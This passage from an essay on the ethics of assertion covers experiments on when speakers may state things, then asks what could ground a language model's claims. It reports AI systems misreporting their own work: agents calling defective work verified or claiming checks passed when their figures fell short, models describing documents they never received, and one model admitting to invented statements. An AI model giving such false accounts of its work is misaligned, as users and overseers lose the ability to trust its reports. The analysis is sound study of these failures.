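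In another version, participants chose Maria's answer from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was right, they most often chose "I do have one". When it was wrong, they most often chose "I probably do have one", but a surprising number wanted Maria to deny having the watch. Since all her evidence indicated that she had it, she could have given that answer only by luck. These participants seem to have based their choice on what they knew rather than on what Maria knew.

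### Advice or a rule

Turri's critics think the word "should" misled people. "You should take the coast road" is usually advice about how to get where you want to go, and ignoring it breaks no rule. Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, so someone who knows that the inventory is wrong can say that she shouldn't claim to have the watch, without thinking that the claim would be improper.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, checked this by asking people what they had meant, and Graham gives the details. Of 202 people who read the false version, 180 said that Maria should not make the claim. Half of these 180 could then pick as many reasons as they liked. 91% picked that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth if she made the claim, and only 10% picked that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to say whether Maria would merely fail in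 her intention or would also break a rule. 64% said she would merely fail in her intention, but 35% thought a rule was involved.

Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the tense, so that Maria has already told her guest that she has the watch and it is too late for advice. In this version, 82% agreed that she should have said it. In a separate group, 73% disagreed that she should *not* have said it.

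In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel replaced the word "should" with "permitted". They told 213 people a similar story, in which Maria relies on an electronic database. When asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch, 18.5% said yes, compared with 76.9% when asked whether she was permitted to.

Turri has defended the original wording in *The distinctive "should" of assertability*. Participants rated a statement's truth, morality, rationality, politeness, legality and foolishness, and truth best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. This suggests that they were not just thinking about manners or the law. But truth would also be the best predictor if participants were judging whether Maria would succeed in telling her guest the truth, as the critics suspect.

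### The speaker's viewpoint and the reader's

The ambiguity of "should" cannot explain everything, because some experimenters used the word and got the opposite result. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) reports two experiments with 1,091 people in total. In one, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has recently switched to a German one. 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese answered that Bob should say that Jill drives an American car.

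Reuter and Brössel suggested that such differences arise because Maria, in Turri's story, knows her inventory is imperfect, so people may have thought she ought to have checked it. When they removed this detail, the share who said she should make the false claim rose from 18.5% to 62.5%. But when Turri deleted only that sentence from the original story, the results didn't change. Marsili and Wiegmann had also left it out, and 89% of their participants still said she should not make the claim.

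Reuter and Brössel also changed their story to say that the database was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to Maria". Kneer's story in *The norm of assertion*, about a woman called June who reads the time from a stopped station clock, also uses the word "unbeknownst". The word reminds readers how things look to the speaker, which may be why so many more of them approved. The table gives the share of people who accepted a false claim that the speaker had good reason to believe.

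| Story | "Should" say it | "Permitted" or "appropriate" to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's inventory, 2021 | 18.8% | Not asked |
| Maria's database, which she knows is imperfect | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| Maria's database, faulty "unbeknownst to Maria" | 62.5% | 87.8% |
| June's station clock | 65% | 85% |
| Jill's car, United States, 2018 | 65% | 90% |
| Jill's car, three countries, 2021 | 75% to 83% | Not asked |

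Asking about permission raises acceptance in every story tested with both wordings. The differences within the "should" column are harder to interpret because the stories differ in several ways. Turri complains that Reuter and Brössel changed too much for their experiment to be a proper replication, and reports that Kneer's early results also reversed once a confound was removed.

Turri agrees that the reader's viewpoint matters, but draws a different conclusion. In a further experiment with 399 people, some were asked whether Maria's evidence "does" or "does not" justify her in saying that she has the watch. When she did not have it, 40% chose "does". Others chose between "actually does" and "only seems to", which discourages people from taking Maria's viewpoint. With these options, 10% chose "actually does" when she did not have the watch, and 83% chose it when she did. Turri concludes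 that, in ordinary thinking, whether a speaker is justified in saying something depends partly on whether it is true.

That may put too much weight on the second pair of options. Someone who has just read that the inventory is wrong could say that it "only seems to" support the claim and mean only that it misled Maria. The first pair gives better evidence for Turri. When given those options, 71% said that Maria's evidence justified her in *thinking* she had the watch, but only 40% said that it justified her in *saying* so. People may want better grounds for telling others something than for believing it themselves, which would be a problem for versions of the justification norm that set the same standard for both.

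### Lucky claims and guesses

The knowledge norm also forbids claims that are well supported but true only by luck. In one version of Kneer's clock story, the clock stopped weeks ago but happens to show the right time when June looks at it. Of the people asked what June should say, 38% thought she knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it. An assistant that read last winter's timetable and happened to be right would be in the same position as June. Turri had found that people's answers about such cases fit the knowledge norm. But Turri's participants had to choose among answers that combined the two judgments, such as that the speaker did not know something yet should say it. Kneer thinks this combination sounds odd enough to put people off.

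People are much less tolerant of guesses. In Kneer's other experiment across the three countries, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. At least 96% of participants in each country accepted his answer when he had found the flight on the departure list, but only 12% of the Americans, 7% of the Germans and 2% of the Japanese accepted it when he had only a hunch.

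People judge a badly supported claim only a little more favourably when it is true. In a study by Reuter and Brössel, Robert tells a friend that Jill is at a party. Jill had told him she wasn't going, but he forgot, and she later changed her mind and went. Only 17% of participants thought he was permitted to say she was there. When Jill had told him she was going but then stayed at home, 81% thought he was permitted to say it, even though it was false.

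Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that people approve of honest mistakes only because they excuse them. Turri showed that this does happen. In Turri's study, a driver named Doreen goes 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic has made her speedometer inaccurate, and only 49% of participants agreed that her speed was in any sense incorrect. Marsili and Wiegmann therefore let the 155 people who had approved of Maria's false claim say that she had broken the rules of conversation inadvertently, but 139 of them said that she had not broken the rules at all. When the experimenters asked about Maria's responsibility without mentioning rules, 26% of those who had called her claim permissible said that she was responsible for telling the truth but had an excuse. So excuses explain some of the approval, but probably not most of it.

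In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili describe experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella on how confident claims affect a speaker's reputation. Speakers lost some credibility when they made confident claims without good evidence, even if the claims were true, but not when they had good evidence and turned out to be wrong. These results do not depend on how people understand "should" or "permitted".

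Together, the experiments suggest that most people want speakers to tell the truth but allow them to say whatever they have good grounds for. This is close to Graham's view that the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones need not. If people judged the assistant as they judge Carlos and Bob, most would accept its answer from the changed timetable and reject both its guesses.

### When the speaker is an AI system

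All the speakers in these experiments are human, and apparently no published study has tested the same questions with an AI system as the speaker. Experimenters could easily run one by describing an assistant that is given Maria's inventory and asking participants whether it was permitted to say that she has the watch. Participants might judge the assistant more strictly than a person because they expect a computer to be accurate, or they might not apply words like "permitted" to it at all.

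People may also be too ready to credit a confident assistant with knowledge. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 Americans whether a man called Steve knew various claims about climate change and an invented phenomenon in astrophysics. They varied whether each claim was true, how well Steve's sources supported it, and whether he was confident or uncertain. His confidence had the largest effect, raising the share who said he knew by about 42 percentage points. Truth raised it by about 18 points, and stronger support from his sources by at most 5. More than half said Steve knew a false claim if he was confident of it.

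This fits badly with Kneer's experiments, in which no more than a quarter of participants said that June or Bob knew something false. Perhaps many of Fischer and colleagues' participants took "Steve knows" to mean little more than "Steve is sure". If people interpret "knows" the same way for machines, they would more readily credit an assistant with knowledge when it states everything in the same confident tone.

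### What developers ask of their models

Developers can tell their models which standard to follow. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond what they know or can work out, particularly if the doubt could affect what the user does or a mistake would have serious consequences. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one.

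The ranking depends on whether an answer is true, so it puts the assistant's answer from the changed timetable at the bottom and a confident lucky guess at the top. A model cannot follow such a ranking directly, because it often cannot tell which of its answers are right. It can follow the instruction about uncertainty, which depends on the model's evidence and becomes stricter as the stakes rise. The instruction is therefore closest to McKinnon's and Gerken's versions of the justification norm.

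Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026. It requires Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is a belief norm. It also requires Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty should reflect evidence and sound reasoning, and that it should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Calibration rules out confident claims that Claude believes for no good reason, so the two requirements together are closest to the justification norm, but they also require belief.

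Anthropic's standard is stricter than Lackey's in one respect, because it requires speakers to believe what they assert. Under Anthropic's standard, Stella, the creationist teacher, could not sincerely assert that humans evolved from earlier species, although she could say that the evidence supports it. The requirements apply only to sincere assertions, so they do not cover a persuasive essay or a role that the user has asked Claude to play. This assumes that Claude can make sincere assertions, but Butlin and Viebahn deny that current systems can.

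Neither company requires its models to state only what they know. Under both sets of rules, the assistant was allowed to give the answer from the changed timetable, provided it had no sign of a late change. Both guesses broke the rules because the assistant stated them flatly without support. Publishing these rules does not guarantee that the models follow them.

### What models make of other speakers

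To follow such rules, a model has to distinguish between belief, knowledge and truth, and earlier models often failed to. In 2024, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues released KaBLE, 13,000 questions about these differences. When a user stated a true belief and asked whether the user held it, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time. When the belief was false, its accuracy fell to 64.4%, often because the model corrected the user's facts instead of answering the question. Developers have since replaced the models in that study several times.

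In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models on a version of Moore's odd sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They had a language model generate simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", picked 200 by hand and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They told each tested model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense.

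Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the contradictions least often and Moore's sentences in between, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentences generally did not make the models accept them more often, so their responses did not depend only on the familiar wording.

The researchers then kept the sentence and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The sentence on Robin's worksheet is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because Robin is only reading the first half aloud. The models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. The classroom had much less effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin would not be reading from the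 worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting something from reading it aloud.

To find out what the models expect of someone who does assert something, the researchers described 12 situations involving a character called Robin and asked how likely she was to say each of four sentences. In one, Robin has checked the evidence for something, such as that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. Almost all the models thought she might well say that the skywalk is not safe. A speaker who followed the justification norm would not say this, because Robin's evidence is against it. A speaker who followed the knowledge norm, whom the researchers did not include, would not say it either, because it is false. Across all the situations, the Qwen and Gemma models and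 Claude Haiku agreed best with a speaker who asserts whatever she believes. With reasoning, the K2 models agreed equally well with a speaker who asserts only what her evidence supports.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that most of the models adopt a belief norm. This conclusion goes further than the question allows, because the models rated what Robin was *likely* to say, not what she was entitled to say. People usually say what they believe, even when their evidence is against it. You could predict that a nervous visitor will call the skywalk dangerous and still think the visitor shouldn't.

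The models also failed to use their own predictions. Many predicted that Robin would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in that situation, yet rated the situation as a real possibility when given the sentence and asked which situations might have produced it. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. The researchers also examined 1,741 samples of written reasoning. Models given no context mostly rejected the sentence by citing Moore's paradox, or the rule that asserting something implies believing it. None of the samples used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she was in a position to assert. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but these samples suggest that the models had learned that such sentences are odd without applying a general standard for speakers.

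The study included only one proprietary model, so larger models from the leading companies may do better. The experiment also tested only how models judge Robin, not what they assert themselves. A model could judge every case correctly and still invent a departure time when a traveller asks for one.

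## What could count as a language model's grounds

When the assistant says the last ferry leaves at 22:40, the traveller may ask how it knows. The assistant could reply that its training makes it right about most things of this kind, that it is confident, that it has the timetable, or that the time follows from other facts it can state. The knowledge norm and the justification norm both require such support, so anyone who thinks AI systems can assert things has to say which of these replies is good enough.

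What could count as a language model's grounds depends partly on the theory of justification. A process reliabilist asks whether the process that produced an answer usually produces true ones, while an evidentialist asks whether the speaker's evidence fits the claim.

| Possible grounds | Reliabilist theory | Evidence-based theory | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable training process | Satisfied for kinds of question the model mostly gets right | Not satisfied by the training alone | The model is reliable on one subject and not on the next |
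| An internal signal of confidence | Satisfied where a high signal usually goes with a right answer | Satisfied weakly, because the signal is evidence about the model and not about the ferry | The signal is high for a mistake the model makes consistently |
| A source in the context or from a tool | Satisfied if the source is reliable and the model reads it correctly | Satisfied if the model uses the source | The source is wrong, or the model ignores it, or a tool guessed |
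| Reasons the model can state | Satisfied if such reasoning usually leads to true answers | Satisfied if the reasons are good and the answer rests on them | The model makes up the reasons after choosing the answer |

### Five definitions of knowledge for a model

Researchers often say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may answer "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the wording changes. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, therefore adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models:

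1. *True belief.* The claim is true and the model believes it. The model must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it.
2. *Justified true belief.* The claim is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for it, such as sound reasoning or a training text that states it.
3. *Knowledge as basic.* The model has the claim in its "knowledge bank".
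4. *Intellectual virtue.* The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth.
5. *Predictive accuracy.* The model probably knows the claim in the first sense, along with the relevant claims that follow from it.

By "believes", they mean only that the model gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives.

They tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So under the first definition, it did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know this under the second, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation, and under the fifth, because almost no mammals lay eggs. The first definition seems too demanding, since hardly anyone believes everything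 that follows from their beliefs.

The third has the opposite problem. Fierro and colleagues base it on Williamson, who thinks knowledge cannot be broken down into parts such as belief and justification. But a model's knowledge bank could contain a falsehood, and Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood.

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers. 62% of them agreed with it, and 47% agreed with justified true belief. Among computer scientists, 57% agreed with each. A lucky guess does not count as knowledge under either definition. Of the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now and 54% said that they do not. The computer scientists were about evenly split (34% yes, 31% no). More people in both groups thought that models could know things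 in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The survey is two years old, and respondents might answer differently about today's models.

### Learning from something that knows nothing

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we may be confusing a model's knowledge with our own when we say it knows the capital of France because it gives the right answer. You can learn what a word means from a dictionary, or which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information and don't know anything. A traveller could likewise learn from the assistant when the ferry leaves, even if the assistant has no knowledge.

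The reverse may also be possible. Suppose the assistant reads the current timetable and so knows the departure time, if it can know things. When it has no timetable, it invents a time in the same tone. The traveller believes the assistant and is right, but would have believed an invented time just as readily. Reliabilists could reasonably doubt that the traveller knows when the ferry leaves, even if the assistant does.

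On the usual view, knowing something includes believing it, so a model can know things only if it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. By contrast, imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective just because you aren't one. A model that has only learned to predict text may contain something like a picture of the world, but the parts of that picture are not beliefs, because the picture can be false without being defective if it helps to predict the text.

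Later training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may come to have truth as one of their standards, and could then be beliefs. But raters can reward only what looks true to them. A model that learned to satisfy them might have states whose standard is approval, which differs from truth whenever a rater is mistaken. Training on answers that someone has checked would bring approval closer to truth. Even if a model has no beliefs, its claims could have good support, as a dictionary's definitions do.

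### A reliable training process

According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because they mostly produce true ones. You can be justified in believing what you see without knowing how your eyesight works, or even that it is reliable. If training has made a model mostly right about European capitals, a reliabilist can say that its answer about France has good grounds, even though the model cannot say where the answer came from.

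Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models come close to this kind of justification but denies that they have the kind that consists in having reasons. For example, you can accept that some infinite numbers are larger than others because mathematicians say so and are reliable, or because you have followed the proof. In Hila's view, a model only passes on information that people have already justified in the second way. Hila worries that people who rely on models will gradually stop checking reasons for themselves.

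Reliability is also relative to a class of questions. An assistant may be very reliable on geography, fairly reliable on ferries and unreliable on ferries to a particular island. The same answer belongs to many classes, and reliabilism has no rule for which one counts. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. For an assistant, the class has to be narrow enough to exclude questions that it answers in a different way. A good record on capitals does not support its answer about a departure time, especially if the ferry company published the timetable after the model's training ended. Assistants are also less reliable on facts that appeared only once in the training text.

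An evidentialist will object that training is the model's history, not evidence it has now. But people are often in a similar position. You probably know that Vienna is the capital of Austria without remembering who told you. Evidentialists usually reply that you still have some evidence, because you seem to remember the fact. If a model has anything comparable, it would be an internal signal of confidence.

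### An internal signal of confidence

Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that you know an answer, even if you cannot recall it at the moment. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied a counterpart in models, without suggesting that models feel anything. They asked a model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and measured the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its reply. The signal is

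J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

so it runs from 0 to 1. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to make the signal match whether its answers were right.

The training helped. In pairs of trivia questions where the model got one right and one wrong, the signal was higher for the one it got right about four times in five, compared with half the time by chance. But the model still classified 43% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer.

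To see what the signal responds to, the researchers had the model answer each of 5,000 trivia questions 16 times. On 1,149 of them, all 16 answers were wrong. For those questions, they measured how often the model had repeated its most common wrong answer.

| Share of the 16 answers that were the same | Questions | Average signal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
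| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 31 | 0.81 |

The signal nearly doubled, although the model was no closer to being right. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. A model that gives the same answer 16 times provides no more independent support for that answer than the extra copies do for the reports.

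The table shows that a high signal can come from a consistent mistake. It cannot show how often a high signal is misleading overall, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the model got wrong. The correlation was also weak (0.24), and the last row contains only 31 questions, so the result does not make the signal worthless. A reliabilist can therefore accept confidence as grounds only for kinds of question on which someone has measured how often confident answers are right. An evidentialist might count confidence as evidence, but only of the kind a clerk gives by saying "I'm sure."

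The text around a question also affects the signal. Fu and colleagues tested a model on 1,460 questions, with and without short texts in front of them. Without added text, the signal averaged 0.60 and the model got 41% right. Related but false sentences raised the signal to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly to 40%. Related true sentences raised the signal only to 0.68, although accuracy rose to 51%. An assistant that has just read about another island's ferries might become more confident about this one's.

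Developers also cannot measure the signal once and rely on it from then on. When the researchers taught seven models new facts in the ordinary way, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six the signal became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### The circuit that chooses between answering and abstaining

Even a good signal helps only if it affects what the model does. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small models just before each produced the first word of its reply. A model scores every possible next word or piece of a word. The researchers took the highest score for any that would begin an answer, such as "The answer is", and subtracted the highest score for any that would begin an abstention, such as "Don't know". A positive result means the model leans towards answering. This difference predicted whether the models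 would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

Many of the questions were unanswerable, either because they had no answer or because the researchers had removed a document that the model needed. The models were less inclined to answer these than answerable questions, so something in them responded to the difference. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of them, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

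The researchers then looked for the parts of each model responsible for this choice. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with many components. The researchers turned components up and down and found that typically about 5% of them affected the choice. Those that favour answering are more common in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act mostly near the end and are often too weak to reverse the choice. When the researchers made the answering components ten times stronger, the models almost never declined questions they could answer. But even when they made the abstaining components 1,000 times stronger, the models still leaned towards answering some of the unanswerable questions.

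A small program that read these components correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. It also reduced the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32% to 13%. So the models contained information about when to answer that they did not fully use.

Like Ingrid, who ignored good evidence about a dangerous neighbourhood, the model fails to use evidence, in this case evidence that it should stay silent. An assistant that answers despite such evidence looks worse than one that has none. But it is unclear whether the information belongs to the model in the way Ingrid's evidence belongs to her, because researchers had to extract it with a separate program, much as a tracker reads footprints in snow. A developer who could use the information and does not is more clearly to blame.

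The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not explain why the model in the previous experiment consistently got some trivia questions wrong. A better abstention circuit would prevent some wrong guesses about ferries, but it would not stop the model from confidently recalling an old timetable.

### A source in the context or from a tool

A current timetable in front of the assistant satisfies both theories if the assistant uses it. Naming a source is not enough, because an assistant can name a paper and misreport what it found. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper had not examined memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because he had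 written the paper.

Assistants can also get information by calling tools, which are other programs that carry out a task and return a result. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, divide tools into those that observe the world, such as a sensor or a database query, those that compute something from observations, such as a sorting program, and those that generate new claims, such as a second language model. They criticize common software for treating all the results alike. Suppose an assistant asks a "medical expert" tool, which is really another language model, about a patient's symptoms. The tool suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software records this as an observation, and the assistant tells the patient, without expressing any doubt, that it is pneumonia.

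Their argument has three steps:

1. A claim gains support only from new observations or from rules of inference that someone has validated, such as a mathematical derivation.
2. Passing a claim through another language model adds neither.
3. The claim therefore has no more support afterwards than it had before, whatever label the software gives it.

They conclude that a better model cannot solve the problem, because even an ideal language model generates claims without observing anything. If the assistant guesses 22:40 and a "travel expert" with no timetable confirms it, the assistant is still guessing. If the guess happens to be right, this looks like a Gettier case, because the apparent justification has nothing to do with why the answer is true.

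They are right about the label, but the second step is too strong. Suppose two models each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so when they agree, they are right in 49 out of 58 cases, or about 84%. A second opinion can therefore add support without any new observation. But if the second model makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, their shared answer is still right only 70% of the time. Models that have learned from much the same text probably share many mistakes, so the real gain will usually be smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

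People also rely on what others tell them. Matilda could know from Nancy that Derek had cancer because Nancy had looked at the scans. A language model that has read the timetable can likewise pass on the timetable's support for a claim. How well a tool's answer is supported depends on the evidence the tool had, and software that records this evidence would let an assistant tell whether an answer came from a timetable or a guess. The timetable may still be out of date, as in the changed timetable case.

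### Reasons the model can state

An evidentialist would probably be most satisfied if the assistant could give its reasons. Suppose it says, "The last ferry waits for the last train, which arrives at 22:25, so it leaves at 22:40." This supports the answer only if the train does arrive then and the ferry does wait for it. Fierro and colleagues make the same point about their platypus example, where the explanation counts as a justification only once someone has verified the steps.

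The answer must also be based on the reasons. An assistant has grounds if it looked up the train and worked out the ferry time, but not if it first produced 22:40 and then made up a story about a train to fit, even though the traveller would read the same words. Developers could test for this by changing the train's arrival time in the assistant's sources, as with the timetable.

Some evidence suggests that a model's written working contains useful information. Fu and colleagues gave a model its own solutions to 440 maths problems, a little at a time, and asked at each stage whether it could solve the problem. When they compared a problem it got right with one it got wrong, its confidence signal was higher for the one it got right in 60% of cases when it had only the question, and in 91% when it had the full solution. But text that merely sounds relevant can also raise confidence, as the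 false sentences about trivia showed.

Reasons give the strongest support in subjects like mathematics, where the reader can check every step. A correct proof establishes its conclusion no matter how the model produced it, which weakens Hila's claim that models can only pass on what people have already justified. The explanation about the train, however, depends on facts about the world, which the traveller cannot check by reading more carefully. A model that made up the departure time could also have made up the train.

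### Saying "I checked"

The traveller might be satisfied if the assistant replied, "I checked the timetable." To support that claim, the assistant needs a record of having opened the timetable. Good general knowledge and a feeling of confidence are not enough. This record is usually easy to keep, so a false report of checking is harder to excuse than a wrong departure time.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared what five AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) said about their finished work with what had actually happened. Confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Anthropic's Opus to 55 for its Sonnet. In the "hard" cases, the agent reported its work as verified although the work had a concrete defect, such as a missing file. The "soft" cases were typically claims that every check had passed when the agent's own figures were below the required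 level. About half of Sonnet's false claims were soft, while the other models' were mostly hard. All five models made some false claims even on tasks they passed in full.

In a hard case, the agent may have checked badly rather than not at all. The soft cases are clearer, because the agent had the figures and misreported them. In both kinds of case, a user who took "verified" as an extra reason to trust the work would have been misled.

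Models also speak as if they had seen things they never received. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the company's older o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. A person who answers a question about a picture implies that they have looked at it.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) logs a session from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a researcher accurate tables from a set of result files. In the same confident tone, the model also gave a wrong description of what one of the study's programs did. The researcher noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and checked the source documents instead of trusting its assurances. Fable 5 then admitted that this description and another false claim were "statements I invented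 to sound complete".

That admission is also a claim about the model's own conduct. The documents show that the description was false, but they cannot show that the model invented it to sound complete. That motive may be just another plausible explanation. The software around a model can provide better evidence by recording which files and web pages the model opened and showing the user that record. If the record contains no timetable, the traveller can see that "I checked" is false without asking the assistant again.

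## What scoring by right, wrong and "I don't know" rewards

Developers can catch one false "I checked" with a log of opened files, but they also need to compare models over thousands of questions. Most tests measure accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and an abstention, such as "I don't know", both score zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring encourages models to guess. They also explain why models make things up in the first place.

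### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, tends to produce falsehoods even if everything in the training text is true. The problem arises with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the text doesn't give someone's birthday, the model can't work it out from the rest, and if it names a date anyway, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

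How often this happens depends on how many birthdays are missing from the text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate what is missing from a sample by counting what appears in it exactly once. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the log. Each of those 20 would have been a new species to someone who had seen only the other 99 birds, so the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements like these would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

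A model that has learned to predict text well will name dates about as often as the text does, so it will also name dates for the missing 20% of birthdays. Nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Before further training, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on a simple observation. What a model has learned can't depend on birthdays it never saw, so we can imagine that someone picks those birthdays at random after training ends. The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

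error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the proportions in the text. If s is 0.2 and N is 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the bound is 18% minus δ.

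A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its training text doesn't read like that. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. It also doesn't apply to capital cities or invented book references, because the training text mentions capitals many times and most publications several times. For the references, Kalai and colleagues suspect instead that models represent such facts poorly.

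The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no facts, since W is then 1. Blind guesses about such facts are often right, even though the model has no better grounds for them than for a guess at a stranger's birthday.

### Why guessing pays

Later training can teach a model to abstain, so the theorem doesn't explain why finished assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. If a blank answer and a wrong one both score zero, guessing is always worthwhile. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that on a test with four options per question, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average and an abstention scores zero.

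Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, under the scoring guide, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing factual errors might get 5 or 6.

They also compared two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

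| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower the first time because it abstained, not because it knew less.

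Such scores plausibly influence how companies build models, because developers use them to choose training data and methods. But Kalai and colleagues don't measure this influence. Ravikumar cites indirect evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models and doesn't show that public leaderboards were responsible.

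Some tests also ask models how confident they are and measure their calibration. This is no substitute for scoring abstentions, because a model that answered every question wrongly would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 0% confidence each time.

### How sure a model has to be

One remedy, long familiar from exams, is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

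p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this is greater than 0. That means p(1 + L) must be greater than L, or

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The table shows the threshold for each of four penalties, and an assistant's expected score for answering when it has a 60% or 80% chance of being right about the last ferry.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
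|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

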